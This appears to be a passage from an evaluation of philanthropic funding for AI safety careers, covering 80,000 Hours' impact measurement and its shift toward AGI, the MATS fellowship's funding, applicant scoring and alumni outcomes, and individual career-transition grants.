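At first Open Philanthropy did not want to give 80,000 Hours more than other donors did. It planned to set the 2018 grant at the smallest of three amounts: $1.25 million, the amount other donors gave in 2017, and the amount that would bring 80,000 Hours' bank balance to $3.75 million. Open Philanthropy reported that the amount from other donors was the smallest, so it gave $510,000. The 2019 grant covered two years, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019), and was nearly five times as large per year.

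80,000 Hours now depends heavily on this funder. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists about £45 million in total donations by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving and between £1 million and £2 million from the next-largest donor. Coefficient Giving probably gave well over £20 million, because the 13 grants come to about £30 million at $1.30 to the pound, or two thirds of the total. Grants dated 2022 to 2024 add up to $26.8 million, and 80,000 Hours spent about $26.1 million in those years, though some of the grant money was presumably for later years.

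More than a quarter of the $39.4 million was for marketing. In 2025 an internal analysis suggested that advertisements on social media and YouTube were not attracting promising users as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted. The organization decided to cut its marketing spending from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

### Putting a number on a career change

For years, 80,000 Hours measured its success by counting "significant plan changes." Its *New definition of a significant plan change* defined one as a case where someone said that 80,000 Hours' work had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. In October 2015, the organization began to weight each change by estimated value so that it couldn't reach its targets with lots of small ones, and the resulting measure was called the "impact-adjusted plan change" (80,000 Hours,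 2016).

The organization rated each change 0.1, 1 or 10, and later introduced ratings of 100 and 1,000. It added up the ratings, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 made 21 points. One point was supposed to be worth about as much as a typical Giving What We Can pledge. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety might earn 10 points, and becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI might earn 100.

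The rating depended on how much good the new career would do and how likely the person was to have chosen it anyway. Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government, was already committed to reducing the risk of human extinction when he applied for advice in 2017. His adviser discussed master's degrees abroad with him and introduced him to people applying for them, and he went to Georgetown University in Washington. He thought there was less than a 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise he would probably have been studying for a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or still working in government there.

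Even with perfect information, credit of this kind doesn't add up to the value of the career change. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a change worth 50 units that needed 49 hours of help from one group and one hour from another. Each group was essential, so each can claim all 50 units. If either group's help had been enough on its own, neither would get any credit. 80,000 Hours admitted this problem but hadn't found a better system.

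### Judging the adviser in 2017

Nick Beckstead investigated the first grant for Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours had reported about 1,500 points since 2011, at an average cost of £472 per point. Beckstead had followed its work for several years. He also spot-checked documents about individual career changes and talked to its chief executive.

He was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful, which would put the cost of a meaningful point at no more than £944. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), he also thought that some of the documents seemed "salesy" and that 80,000 Hours had understated how much other effective altruism groups contributed. Many of 80,000 Hours' biggest successes seemed to him to come from networking that would be hard to do on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy made the second year of marketing money, about $375,000, conditional on good results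 from the first.

Funding 80,000 Hours was still reasonable. If a career change worth as much as a lifetime pledge costs less than £1,000, an adviser can exaggerate its impact considerably and still be good value.

In December 2016, Open Philanthropy also forecast a 66% chance that 80,000 Hours would claim at least 1,500 impact-adjusted plan changes in 2017, and a 33% chance that it would claim at least 2,400. 80,000 Hours was then recording about 150 a month, a pace of 1,800 a year. Whether the forecasts came true depends on which of 80,000 Hours' later totals one uses.

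| When 80,000 Hours counted | Ratings and weights | Points for 2017 | At least 1,500? | At least 2,400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 0.1, 1 and 10, as when the forecasts were made | 1,205 | No | No |
| December 2017 | Adds 100 and 1,000 | about 2,400 | Yes | Borderline |
| 2018 review | Drops 0.1 and corrects earlier ratings | 2,211 | Yes | No |
| 2018 review | 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000, its best guess at true values | 3,072 | Yes | Yes |

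The first row is the fairest answer because it uses the unit as it existed when Open Philanthropy made its forecast. By that count, 80,000 Hours missed both thresholds. The higher totals also depend on one person, the only one whose change was rated 1,000. 80,000 Hours calculated that, without that person, its 2018 total of 1,713 would have been 28% higher than its 2017 total. That implies about 1,340 points for everyone else in 2017, which is still below 1,500.

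80,000 Hours' own target for 2017 was to triple its points, but it dropped that target partway through the year after deciding to concentrate on changes rated 10, which took about two years from a person's first visit to the website. It stopped giving workshops and put two full-time staff on individual advice. Changes rated 10 rose from 19 to 50.

The forecasts were about what 80,000 Hours would *claim*, so it could make them come true by rating its successes more generously. There is no sign that it changed the weights for this reason, and its staff had come to think that the best career changes were worth perhaps 100 times as much as an ordinary one. But a forecast of how many advisees would hold particular jobs two years later would have been harder to influence.

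### Why the unit was dropped

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy later contacted some of the people who had made the top-rated career changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than the review had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours calls its credulity about career changes the most important mistake it discovered in 2019.

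The error mattered because 80,000 Hours estimated that about 70% of its impact came from changes rated at 100 points or more, and it had recorded only about 20 of these by the end of 2018. After Cotra's inquiry, five of them failed to meet a stricter standard. Staff had also rated similar cases inconsistently, and many donors hadn't found the points useful.

Cotra's estimate closely fits Beckstead's doubts from 2016. Open Philanthropy had suspected from the start that 80,000 Hours claimed too much, but it made two more grants before learning from Cotra's calls by how much. A few such calls in 2017 would have cost very little compared with a grant of more than $1 million.

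In 2019, 80,000 Hours replaced its points system for career changes with quicker criteria for most changes and detailed case studies of the most valuable ones. Its staff no longer take people's word that it redirected their careers. The main measures in its 2025 review are visits, hours of listening, calls and searches for candidates, which are easier to count but weaker evidence of whether anyone made a better choice.

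### The move toward advanced AI

80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

80,000 Hours thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It wanted to help people influence the technology before laws and norms were settled. It also said it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

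80,000 Hours did not change its ranking of problems, which AI had topped since 2016, but its emphasis on AI had gone back and forth. In 2020, staff found that engaged readers thought the organization valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to other work on the long-term future, than it did, so it began promoting a wider range of careers. By mid-2022 it suspected that it was playing AI down too much. Niel Bowerman, whom it had hired in 2017 to work on AI policy, became chief executive in January 2024.

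After the change, writers would produce almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, though the old articles stayed online. They added guides to dangers such as small groups using AI to seize power. The job board kept listing work on global health, climate change and animal welfare, but its staff spent less time looking for those jobs. Advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI, began to approach promising people directly. They also raised the standard for applicants, which reduced calls by about 20%.

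Headhunting changed the most. A search used to take two to five hours of staff time, but a system based on a language model cut that to as little as five minutes, followed by a human check. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than double its previous record. The effect of these searches is less clear. After 491 searches since 2023, 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements in which its list of candidates had made some difference.

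By early 2026 the headhunters were partly returning to human searches assisted by AI, because they thought a few excellent lists were worth more than many good ones. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* also describes a trial version of AdvisorBot, which helps people prepare for calls and gives career advice itself. The organization had grown to 50 staff, but only four were advisers, with a target of about 300 calls a quarter. It planned to publish a new edition of its career guide in late May, with two added chapters on AI.

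80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. At the 45 employers that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates. It also sent more weak candidates than in 2024. Employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, so the extra applications seem to have been more a nuisance than a serious problem.

### Objections to the change

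Many users had come to 80,000 Hours for advice on problems other than AI. In its 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents put AI safety and policy among the most pressing problems, but 49% chose climate change and 47% chose poverty and health. Respondents could choose more than one, so many presumably cared about AI as well as other problems.

One commenter on the EA Forum argued that smaller groups could not soon replace 80,000 Hours, a broad career adviser with 13 years of experience and a trusted name. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to keep that role and start a separate organization for AI. A representative of 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still build one. The representative added that the existing site did not convey how urgent the organization thought AI was, and that it had to decide how to use its existing staff. Jess Binksmith, another staff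 member, said the career guide and planning template should be useful whatever problem a reader prefers to work on.

That reply works better for general advice, such as how to compare job offers, than for specialist knowledge, which goes out of date faster. A guide to careers in animal welfare, for example, becomes less useful each year if nobody updates it. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would get less attention and pointed readers to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, which also give career advice.

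Others worried about relying on a contested forecast. A commenter called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise publicly that it would return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing but would need strong reasons to change course. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours conceded that it is hard to pursue a goal with enough focus and also stay open to changing it.

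In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" in its announcement to "AGI within the next decade." It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. It kept its strategy, which was sensible because new recruits would have a few more years to become useful. But the new wording is harder to prove wrong by any particular date, so the promise untanglerfish wanted would be more useful now than in 2025.

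Another concern is that 80,000 Hours depends on one donor. Open Philanthropy classes all 13 grants as work on global catastrophic risks, which gives 80,000 Hours a financial reason to agree that such risks come first. Readers can take this into account because 80,000 Hours publishes a list of its donors, but few people seeking career advice are likely to look for it.

There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy had any part in the 2025 decision. 80,000 Hours gave its own reasons and did not mention the funder in the announcement. It had put AI at the top of its list before receiving its first grant from Open Philanthropy, and it kept receiving grants after it began promoting a wider range of careers in 2020.

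### When advice does harm

In a call before 2019, an 80,000 Hours adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to advance their career, and later regretted it because it might help someone develop dangerous technology. The call may have increased the kind of risk that 80,000 Hours wants to reduce.

Advice can also go out of date while people are following it. In early 2018, leading AI safety researchers told 80,000 Hours that technical researchers should be able to get into one of the top three or so doctoral programs in machine learning. 80,000 Hours raised its own standard to the top ten. Some people it had advised in 2017 were already following the older, easier standard, and it wasn't confident enough in the new one to tell them to stop. It was somewhat reassured that their studies would also prepare them for engineering or AI policy.

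80,000 Hours' website is popular, so a mistake on it can reach many more people than a mistake in an advising call. Its career guide led some readers to take consulting jobs for general experience, when staff thought most of them should go straight into work on a pressing problem. The site also presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a good example of someone who earned money to give it away. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours removed most references to him and changed how it vets such stories.

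80,000 Hours argues that harm is much rarer than benefit, partly because people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. This is plausible for someone who hates her new job, but less reassuring in the biology case, where the advisee published before seeing the problem. A person who spends four years on the wrong doctorate may also never learn what the better choice was.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours began formally recording harmful career changes and giving them negative ratings. It had found five, compared with more than 2,100 beneficial ones, and said there were probably others. That year it also added a question to its user survey about ways it had made people's careers worse. But only 3,909 people, about 0.24% of the site's traffic, completed an impact survey that year, and those who regret taking the advice may be the least likely to reply.

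Cotra's method would reveal more of the harm. Someone from outside the organization could call a random sample of advisees one year and three years after their sessions, and ask what they gave up as well as what they gained. The advisers could also choose by lottery among applicants who look equally promising, then compare the careers of those who got a call with those of the applicants who didn't. More than 3,800 people joined a waiting list for advice in 2018, so there would have been plenty of people to compare.

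## Training researchers through mentored fellowships

An adviser can persuade someone to try AI safety research, but that person still has to learn how to do it. Many people learn through mentored fellowships, which usually last a few months and pay a stipend. Open Philanthropy has supported several of these programs. MATS is the best one to study because Open Philanthropy has funded it since its trial run, and there is a lot of information about how it selects fellows and where they go afterwards.

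### How MATS began

Stanford students started MATS in late 2021 as a part-time project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The name then stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021) described a trial that had been running for six weeks under Hubinger, an alignment researcher. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for students to spend two months on alignment problems with a mentor.

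For the next round, SERI recruited more mentors, including Beth Barnes and John Wentworth, and applicants answered questions specific to the mentor they wanted. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, 31 fellows and seven mentors took part. They worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight.

MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. That is just over one fellow per mentor, down from more than four, which should give each fellow more attention unless several mentors share a project. In 2026 MATS also began running three programs a year and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organizations. Its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

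### What a fellow does

The summer 2026 MATS program lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, in London or online. It offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, a private room, meals and travel (MATS, 2026).

A fellow usually spends the early weeks choosing a project with her mentor. She writes a research plan, tries different approaches, and often revises or abandons her original idea. Near the end she presents a poster at a symposium for people in the field. MATS has no set curriculum and discourages applicants who want clear assignments or a credential for their résumé.

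Mentors differ in how often they meet fellows and how much they tell them what to do. Some discuss only the overall direction, while others get into technical details. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, the less helpful mentors were generally those with little time or mentoring experience.

Each fellow also has a research manager, who checks on progress, comments on plans and helps with job applications, papers or stalled projects. MATS deliberately keeps this support separate from evaluation. A fellow who has wasted three weeks may not want to tell her mentor, whose endorsement she will need to stay longer, but she can tell her research manager.

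After 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a paid extension of six to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About 75% of fellows continue. Even if every extension lasted only six months, the average across all fellows would be nearly 20 weeks in the extension, compared with 12 in the main program.

The extension matters because 12 weeks is a short time to produce publishable research. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS found that more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Funding had become a bigger obstacle during the program, perhaps because fellows had learned how hard it was to get. Of the 36 people in the extension that followed, 75% published something, according to MATS, though this included blog posts and code. Conferences accepted 57% of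 those results.

Some fellows may not need the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without it. But the survey reached only people who had accepted the stipend and attended, and cutting it would presumably exclude many of the other 70%. Computing is becoming a larger expense than the stipend. The autumn 2026 program offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, nearly twice the summer computing rate.

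### What the funder paid

MATS became a separate organization in about 2024. Before that, most of Open Philanthropy's funding for it went through two nonprofits: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which was MATS's legal sponsor, and AI Safety Support. The AI company Conjecture received money for an office and operations in London.

| Date | Purpose | Recipient | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
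| November 2021 | Trial program | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2022 | London extension | Conjecture | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | BERI | $2,047,268 | Good Ventures |
| April 2023 | London extension, third cohort | Conjecture | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
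| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | BERI | $428,942 | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | General program costs | BERI | $2,641,368 | Good Ventures |
| November 2023 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
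| June 2024 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | MATS | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | Extension for up to ten mentors and scholars | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Longterm Wiki |
| December 2024 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 | MATS | $660,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2025 | Research costs, winter 2024–25 | MATS | $2,321,550 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | General support for two years | MATS | $23,648,000 | Longterm Wiki |

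These grants total about $43 million. The figure is approximate because the $2.3 million for research costs covers two grants, and one of them may be the $660,000 grant from December 2024.

More than half of the money came in the last grant. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* marks its record of that grant as having failed a source check, but the amount is probably right. MATS's list of donations, *Financial Transparency*, includes a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025. That is $20 less than half the grant, and a bank charge would explain the difference.

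MATS lists no cash donations for 2026, only about $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products. The second half of the two-year grant would normally arrive in 2026, so the list may be out of date. A new grant is also possible, and MATS will probably need one. Three cohorts of 120 people would cost about $9.7 million a year in stipends and computing at the summer 2026 rates. The current grant averages $11.8 million a year, which would leave about $2 million for housing, food, staff and extensions.

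MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, including $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. It would find it hard to survive if they withdrew their support. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* also advertises places for fellows on the funder's technical safety team, where they help lead grant investigations. This is good training for a job that few people know how to do. But a fellow there could assess a proposal from someone she met at MATS, so the team needs clear recusal rules.

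### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS (2026) provides detailed evidence on selection in 31 short analyses of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni outcomes. The collection lists no author or publisher, but somebody working for MATS almost certainly produced it, because it uses applicants' test scores and mentors' ratings of individual fellows and recommends changes to the next selection round.

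The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables beside it, and the tables are probably more reliable. For example, according to the commentary, applicants for the compute infrastructure track got through most stages more easily than applicants for empirical research, but in the table they did worse at every stage.

Before 2026, each mentor's group, or "stream," reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS first reviewed applicants centrally. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against a set of criteria. Applicants with high enough grades could apply to particular streams, which ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* is the source of the numbers below.

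| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS often gives a figure of about 600 people in the last stage, which seems to cover only the empirical track, with 638 of the 804. The 63 people who were ranked by a stream but got no offer went on a waiting list.

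### Scoring an applicant

For empirical research, MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams she applied to, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area and 0.60 if it is distant.

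Suppose a physicist has these grades out of ten: 8 for research skills, 5 for machine learning engineering, 6 for software engineering, 9 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. Her research is in an adjacent area, so her research grade falls from 8 to 6.8. Her technical execution grade is 0.50 × 5 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.20 × 9 = 6.1. Her overall score is 0.50 × 6.8 + 0.35 × 6.1 + 0.15 × 7 = 6.6. If MATS judged her research area to be distant instead, her overall score would fall to 5.6, even though her abilities would be the same.

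MATS chose these weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* uses 480 applicants in the last stage to calculate which weights would best have predicted the streams' rankings. Research skills and mathematics would count for more, and machine learning engineering would count for nothing. These weights would reverse the order of the physicist and a hypothetical machine learning engineer.

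| | MATS's weight | Fitted weight | Physicist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | 0.50 | 0.571 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 | 6 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.234 | 9 | 5 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.047 | 7 | 7 |
| **Score with MATS's weights** | | | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| **Score with fitted weights** | | | 7.2 | 6.1 |

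The fitted weights predict rankings only slightly better, and the difference could be chance. Fitting them also assumes that the streams' choices were correct. It would be better to base the weights on who does good research afterwards.

### What the score can and cannot do

The score works well for ruling people out. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that when an applicant for empirical research whom a stream ranked is compared with one whom no stream ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 82% of the time. That overstates the score's value, because people with low scores rarely reached the stage where a stream could rank them. Among those who did reach it, the figure was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

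Predicting who will do well once admitted is much harder. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications to three earlier cohorts with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings within the three cohorts. Each comparison covered only 55 to 67 fellows, so the two higher figures are probably too high. Much of a fellowship's success depends on things that aren't in any application, such as whether the project works or the fellow gets along with her mentor.

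The ratings are a rough measure too. Mentors grade fellows on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but fellows who score high on one tend to score high on the others. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts. This could mean that MATS kept its standards as it grew, or that mentors rate fellows relative to their peers.

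Coding tests are the most disputed part of the process. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* finds that scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). It therefore recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

That recommendation seems premature, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Suppose MATS admits anyone whose grades for research and coding add up to at least 14. A fellow who scores 5 for coding needs at least 9 for research, while one who scores 9 for coding needs only 5. The weak coders would therefore do about as well as the strong ones, even if coding helped everyone. The same problem affects the finding that the overall score did not predict results on a work test designed by Anthropic, which 87 applicants took after passing earlier filters.

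Some evidence also favors the coding test. Streams ranked five of the 14 people who reached the last stage through a special route for strong coding results, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had qualified in the normal way. MATS could learn more by admitting a few promising people without looking at their coding results and comparing their later work with everyone else's. For a later round, MATS kept standardized assessments of technical skill, along with tests of research taste, the ability to pick good problems and approaches.

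A single formula also suits some streams better than others. Streams that study the inner workings of neural networks favored mathematics and research skills, while those working on controlling untrustworthy AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills. An applicant with the right abilities for one stream can miss the cutoff before its mentor sees her application.

More worryingly, the process may favor insiders. MATS wants talented people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook," but the relevance multiplier lowers the score of anyone who has worked in another field. Of all the types of reference, those from people at AI safety organizations best predicted who got in. The analysis recommends pointing out these references to reviewers, though they added little to predictions of mentors' ratings once other information was available. An undergraduate from a well-connected university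 group can get such a reference far more easily than an equally good student in Lagos.

The formula doesn't include a person's motivation to reduce the risks from AI. MATS separately scores applicants on how well their ideas about reducing risk fit the program's aims, which may help keep out people who would go on to work on AI capabilities.

Applicants whose answers looked AI-written seem to have done worse, although MATS had no explicit policy on AI use and was using a language model to grade them. The analysis recommends an easy fix, which is to tell applicants what is allowed.

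### Where the early alumni went

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were employed or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

Together, the first two groups make up 78% of respondents, all in alignment work. But the response rate implies that about 157 people got the survey and about 85 did not answer, so the share among all recipients depends heavily on what those people were doing.

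| Share of non-respondents in alignment work | Share of all alumni in alignment work |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half the rate of those who replied | 57% |
| The same rate as those who replied | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is likely. People who left the field were probably less interested in filling out a form about it, so the true share at the time was probably somewhat below 78%. If we count only people with jobs or internships in alignment, the limits are 22% and 76%.

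Someone working "independently" may have a generous grant and regular collaborators, or may be between jobs and writing blog posts. One alum had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome."

The reported share of alumni working on capabilities also calls for caution. MATS originally reported 7%, or five people, but corrected the figure because two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered and two others had replied after the cutoff date. Including the two late replies would give 4.1%, though MATS points out that other alumni also replied late. The jobs MATS describes include work on Anthropic's pretraining team. Missing responses matter even more for a rare outcome like this. If 10% of the people who didn't reply worked on capabilities,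 the share among all alumni would be about 6%.

MATS also asked what difference the program had made. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly a LessWrong post. MATS reports that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Because that figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many people gave the stronger one. When asked how MATS had helped with job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% having something to show employers.

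Other fellows were as important as mentors. MATS found that 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or added a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Nearly two thirds met someone they went on to do research with. These results support housing fellows together, which remote programs can't easily replicate.

A few people reported downsides. One had annoyed a doctoral supervisor by leaving temporarily to do unrelated work, another said they would have become a better engineer by staying in an ordinary job, and a third came away feeling out of place in the field. One alum would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that doing so was good. That alum would still count as a success if success were measured by the number of people working in AI safety.

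### The 2025 survey

A later survey received 123 replies from people in cohorts one to eight. MATS warns that respondents chose whether to answer and were disproportionately engaged and successful, so the results are closer to an upper limit than an average. MATS had supported more than 500 people by January 2026, so perhaps a quarter of all alumni replied.

According to the commentary on the survey about how MATS had helped, respondents mostly named connections and a stronger résumé, and named skills less often, but skill comes first in the table.

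| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The commentary makes sense only if the résumé, connections and references count as one group, which has 75 mentions. Grouping them is reasonable, since all three help a person get hired without making her better at research. But no single benefit had more mentions than skill, which also ranked above career capital in the 2024 answers about jobs.

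The difference matters to a funder because the field gains if MATS makes people better researchers, even when they take jobs that someone else would have filled. If it mostly makes them look better to employers, some of the benefit to fellows comes at the expense of equally good people who were rejected. References still have some value, because they help employers hire the right person and waste less time. The survey can't separate these effects, since fellows may not know whether an employer hired them for the skills they gained or because they had attended MATS.

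The results on jobs are less useful. In the commentary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organizations, depending on the cohort, but the figures in the table range from 83% to 100%. About 64% of the 106 people in the table had published something since the program. As expected, the most recent cohorts published least, since they had the least time to do so.

### Apollo Research

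MATS estimates that around 10% of its alumni have helped found an AI safety organization or research team, more than 30 in all. The best-known case is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a MATS fellow.

In MATS's recruitment material, Hobbhahn credits the program with Apollo's existence, and he told Bergal the same. An unnamed respondent to the 2024 survey also wrote that Apollo would not exist without MATS, though this may well have been Hobbhahn.

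A founder's testimony is better evidence than a typical survey answer, because he knows what he was planning to do before the program and whom he met there. But it can't show what he would have done without the program. He might have started a similar organization a year later, or joined another lab and done much of the same research. He also has a reason to speak well of MATS, since people from Apollo mentor its fellows.

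Even so, Apollo could justify a lot of spending on MATS. Grants through the end of the third cohort totaled about $5.5 million. If they produced one valuable organization that would not otherwise exist, they were probably worthwhile even without counting anyone else's career. MATS is therefore hard to evaluate by averages. A survey that counts Hobbhahn as one person employed in alignment misses most of his effect, and the scoring formula doesn't obviously account for the ability to start an organization. The founding track that MATS added in 2026 is a sensible response.

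### Other fellowships

MATS is now one of many such programs, which differ mainly in how much time they take and who pays. Astra, run by Constellation in Berkeley, is the most similar to MATS. Its fellows receive a stipend and work full-time, for three to six months in recent rounds.

SPAR, which Kairos runs, requires a much smaller commitment. Participants work part-time and remotely for about three months, usually without pay. Students can therefore try research without leaving university, and the program can take far more people than would fit in an office.

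ERA, based in Cambridge, England, offers a paid full-time program of about two months. Open Philanthropy gave it $2,344,072 for AI fellowships in 2025, roughly a tenth of the two-year grant to MATS.

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which has recently lasted about four months, and pays the fellows' stipends itself. Fellows can work with researchers at a frontier lab, and the lab can assess people it might hire over several months. Both benefit, but fellows who hope to be hired may be less willing to study problems that would embarrass the company.

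Coefficient Giving supports all of these except Anthropic's. An applicant who fails to get into MATS can try Astra, SPAR or ERA, where different mentors will judge the application. But the programs aren't fully independent, because a change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could affect them all at once. It is also hard to tell from length and pay which program produces the best researchers, but a dataset covering nine fellowships can help.

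## Paying individuals to change careers

Since 2020 Open Philanthropy has given money directly to individuals through a program now called career development and transition funding (CDTF). The program supports people whose plans don't fit a fellowship like MATS, which comes with a mentor, fixed dates and often a particular city. These are people such as an engineer who needs a master's degree first, or a consultant who wants three months to find out where she could be useful.

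### From scholarships to career changes

Open Philanthropy reported that a forerunner of its 2020 program paid for individuals to study for or explore careers in AI policy. The 2020 program covered more subjects, but Open Philanthropy described it as early-career funding, mainly for graduate study, for people who wanted to improve the long-term future. Anyone who qualified for its separate biosecurity program had to apply there instead.

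Applications initially closed in January. Bastian Stern, who worked on the program, explained that graduate students usually have to accept a university's offer by mid-April, so a March deadline would have left his team about four weeks to decide. The early date excluded people who learned in February or March that their university wouldn't pay, and he suggested that they try the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy moved the deadline to June 1 in 2022 and later dropped it.

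Open Philanthropy then renamed the program CDTF, opened it to people later in their careers, and merged the biosecurity scholarship into it. Open Philanthropy said it had already been paying for internships, independent study and other activities, and that it expected graduate study to remain a large share of the grants. CDTF was still open in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives examples of suitable applicants, including a physics PhD who wants six months to teach herself machine learning, a student going to law school to prepare for government work, and a professor taking a year's sabbatical to look into AI safety. Applicants can live in any country.

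### What an applicant has to show

Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a two-page CV, academic transcripts and answers to a few questions. Some also have a brief video interview. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within six weeks, and can sometimes decide sooner for people who need it. It has no quota and funds everyone it judges to be above its usual standard.

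It applies three tests:

- **Engagement and ability.** The applicant should have thought deeply about catastrophic risks or the long-term future, and have skills that could make a substantial difference.
- **A plausible path.** She should explain which careers the grant might open up, and how work in them could reduce the risks. The plan can be uncertain, or even unlikely to succeed, if she has thought about it critically.
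- **A difference from the money.** She should be unable to find enough funding elsewhere, or have only funding with serious restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties or limits on what she can research.

Under the third test, Coefficient Giving can reject a very good applicant because a university has already offered her equivalent support. This is sensible, since the money can then go to someone without an offer. But the test mainly concerns other funding, and someone who has none might still have changed careers by studying in the evenings, in which case the grant makes the change faster.

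Recipients must also report any other income during the grant period, and Coefficient Giving may then reduce or shorten the grant. This saves money but gives recipients less reason to take part-time work, which could help them if the new career doesn't work out.

### The published sums

Open Philanthropy recorded $6,725,013 in career development and transition grants for 2022 to 2024. It has separate records for the program's earlier years, the biosecurity scholarships, and people who lost grants when FTX collapsed.

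| Grants to individuals | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career funding | February 2021 | $1,766,373 |
| Early-career funding | February 2022 | $4,830,145 |
| Biosecurity scholarships | 2022 | $985,926 |
| Biosecurity scholarships | 2023 | $352,312 |
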